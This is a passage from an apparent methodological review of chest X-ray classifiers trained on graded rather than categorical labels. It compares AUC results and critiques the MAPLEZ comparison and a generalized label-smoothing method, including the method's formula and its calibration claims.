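| Consolidation | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 13% | 0.9% |
| Edema | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 12% | 1.4% |
| Lung opacity | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 12% | 3.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 8% | 1.8% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 6% | 13% |
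| Pneumothorax | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.935 | about 1% | 0.5% |

Graded probabilities helped most for atelectasis and consolidation, the two findings with the most labels in the middle of the range, as one would expect if grading works. But they made no difference for edema, and categorical labels scored slightly higher for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion.

The "stable" results are harder to explain. Radiologists describe the heart as stable far more often than anything else, yet leaving out the "stable" cases made almost no difference for cardiomegaly and raised the AUC by 0.005 for pneumothorax, where only one label in 200 was "stable". Better heart labels could conceivably improve pneumothorax detection, because the findings share most of the network, but this seems unlikely to explain the gain.

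Pneumothorax also dominates the weighted AUC because one set of 24,709 test images, labelled only for that finding, carries 71% of the weight. With so many images, even a difference of 0.003 is statistically significant. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues averaged three training runs for each version, which reduces chance variation in training, but their significance tests account only for chance in the choice of test patients, not in the training runs. A small p-value therefore shows that these particular classifiers differ but doesn't establish that the graded targets caused the difference.

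For each labeller whose output allowed it, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues could use either categories or probabilities, depending on which did better on validation images. They used probabilities for MAPLEZ but categories for Medical-Diff-VQA, the rule-based baseline. This is weak evidence against using a table to convert phrases to fixed probabilities. The fixed values may have been too crude to help, but the validation labels also came from Medical-Diff-VQA, so the choice was not an independent test.

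### Generalised label smoothing

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, use an ordinal score instead of a probability. Each finding gets a whole number *u* from −3 (definitely absent) through 0 (fully ambiguous) to 3 (definitely present). The score determines a smoothing rate *r*, and the rate determines the target:

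*r* = 1 − 0.417|*u*|

target = (1 − *r*)*y* + *r*/2

Here *y* is 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one. For a score of 2, *r* is 1 − 0.834 = 0.166, so the target is 0.834 + 0.083 = 0.917. For a score of 0, *r* is 1 and the target is 0.5 regardless of *y*.

The two formulas reduce to a straight line, target = 0.5 + 0.2085*u*. Scores of 1 and −1 give 0.71 and 0.29, nearly the same as the 0.7 and 0.3 in the conversion table. Definite findings, at the ends of the scale, get targets of 1.125 and −0.125, which are outside the range of possible probabilities.

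Zhang, Gu and colleagues intend these extreme targets to make the classifier learn more from confident reports. With an ordinary positive label, the gradient on the classifier's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which shrinks toward zero as the probability *p* approaches 1. With a target of 1.125, it is proportional to 1.125 − *p*, so it does not approach zero.

This should make the predicted probabilities too extreme. Suppose all the reports on a group of similar images are definite, and a share *t* are positive. The average target is 1.125*t* − 0.125(1 − *t*) = 1.25*t* − 0.125. If 80% are positive, the classifier learns to predict 0.875 rather than 0.8, and if more than 90% are positive, training pushes the prediction towards 1.

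In the main results, the network of Zhang, Gu and colleagues has the highest AUC for 13 of 14 findings. But the networks it is compared with have different architectures, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the graded targets helped. In their ablation study, which is more relevant, they report that the smoothing loss improved mean AUC the most, but they present the result as a chart and give no numbers in the text.

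There are other reasons for caution. The smoothing parameters are 0.417 and 1 in one passage but 0.3 and 0.2 in another, with no explanation of how the two pairs are related. The reference list credits the MAPLEZ paper to the wrong authors. The "mass" category includes twisted aortas, which are not masses, so its scores may not be comparable with those from other datasets. Zhang, Gu and colleagues describe their method as well calibrated, but they evaluate it by AUC, which would hardly change if the probabilities were too extreme.
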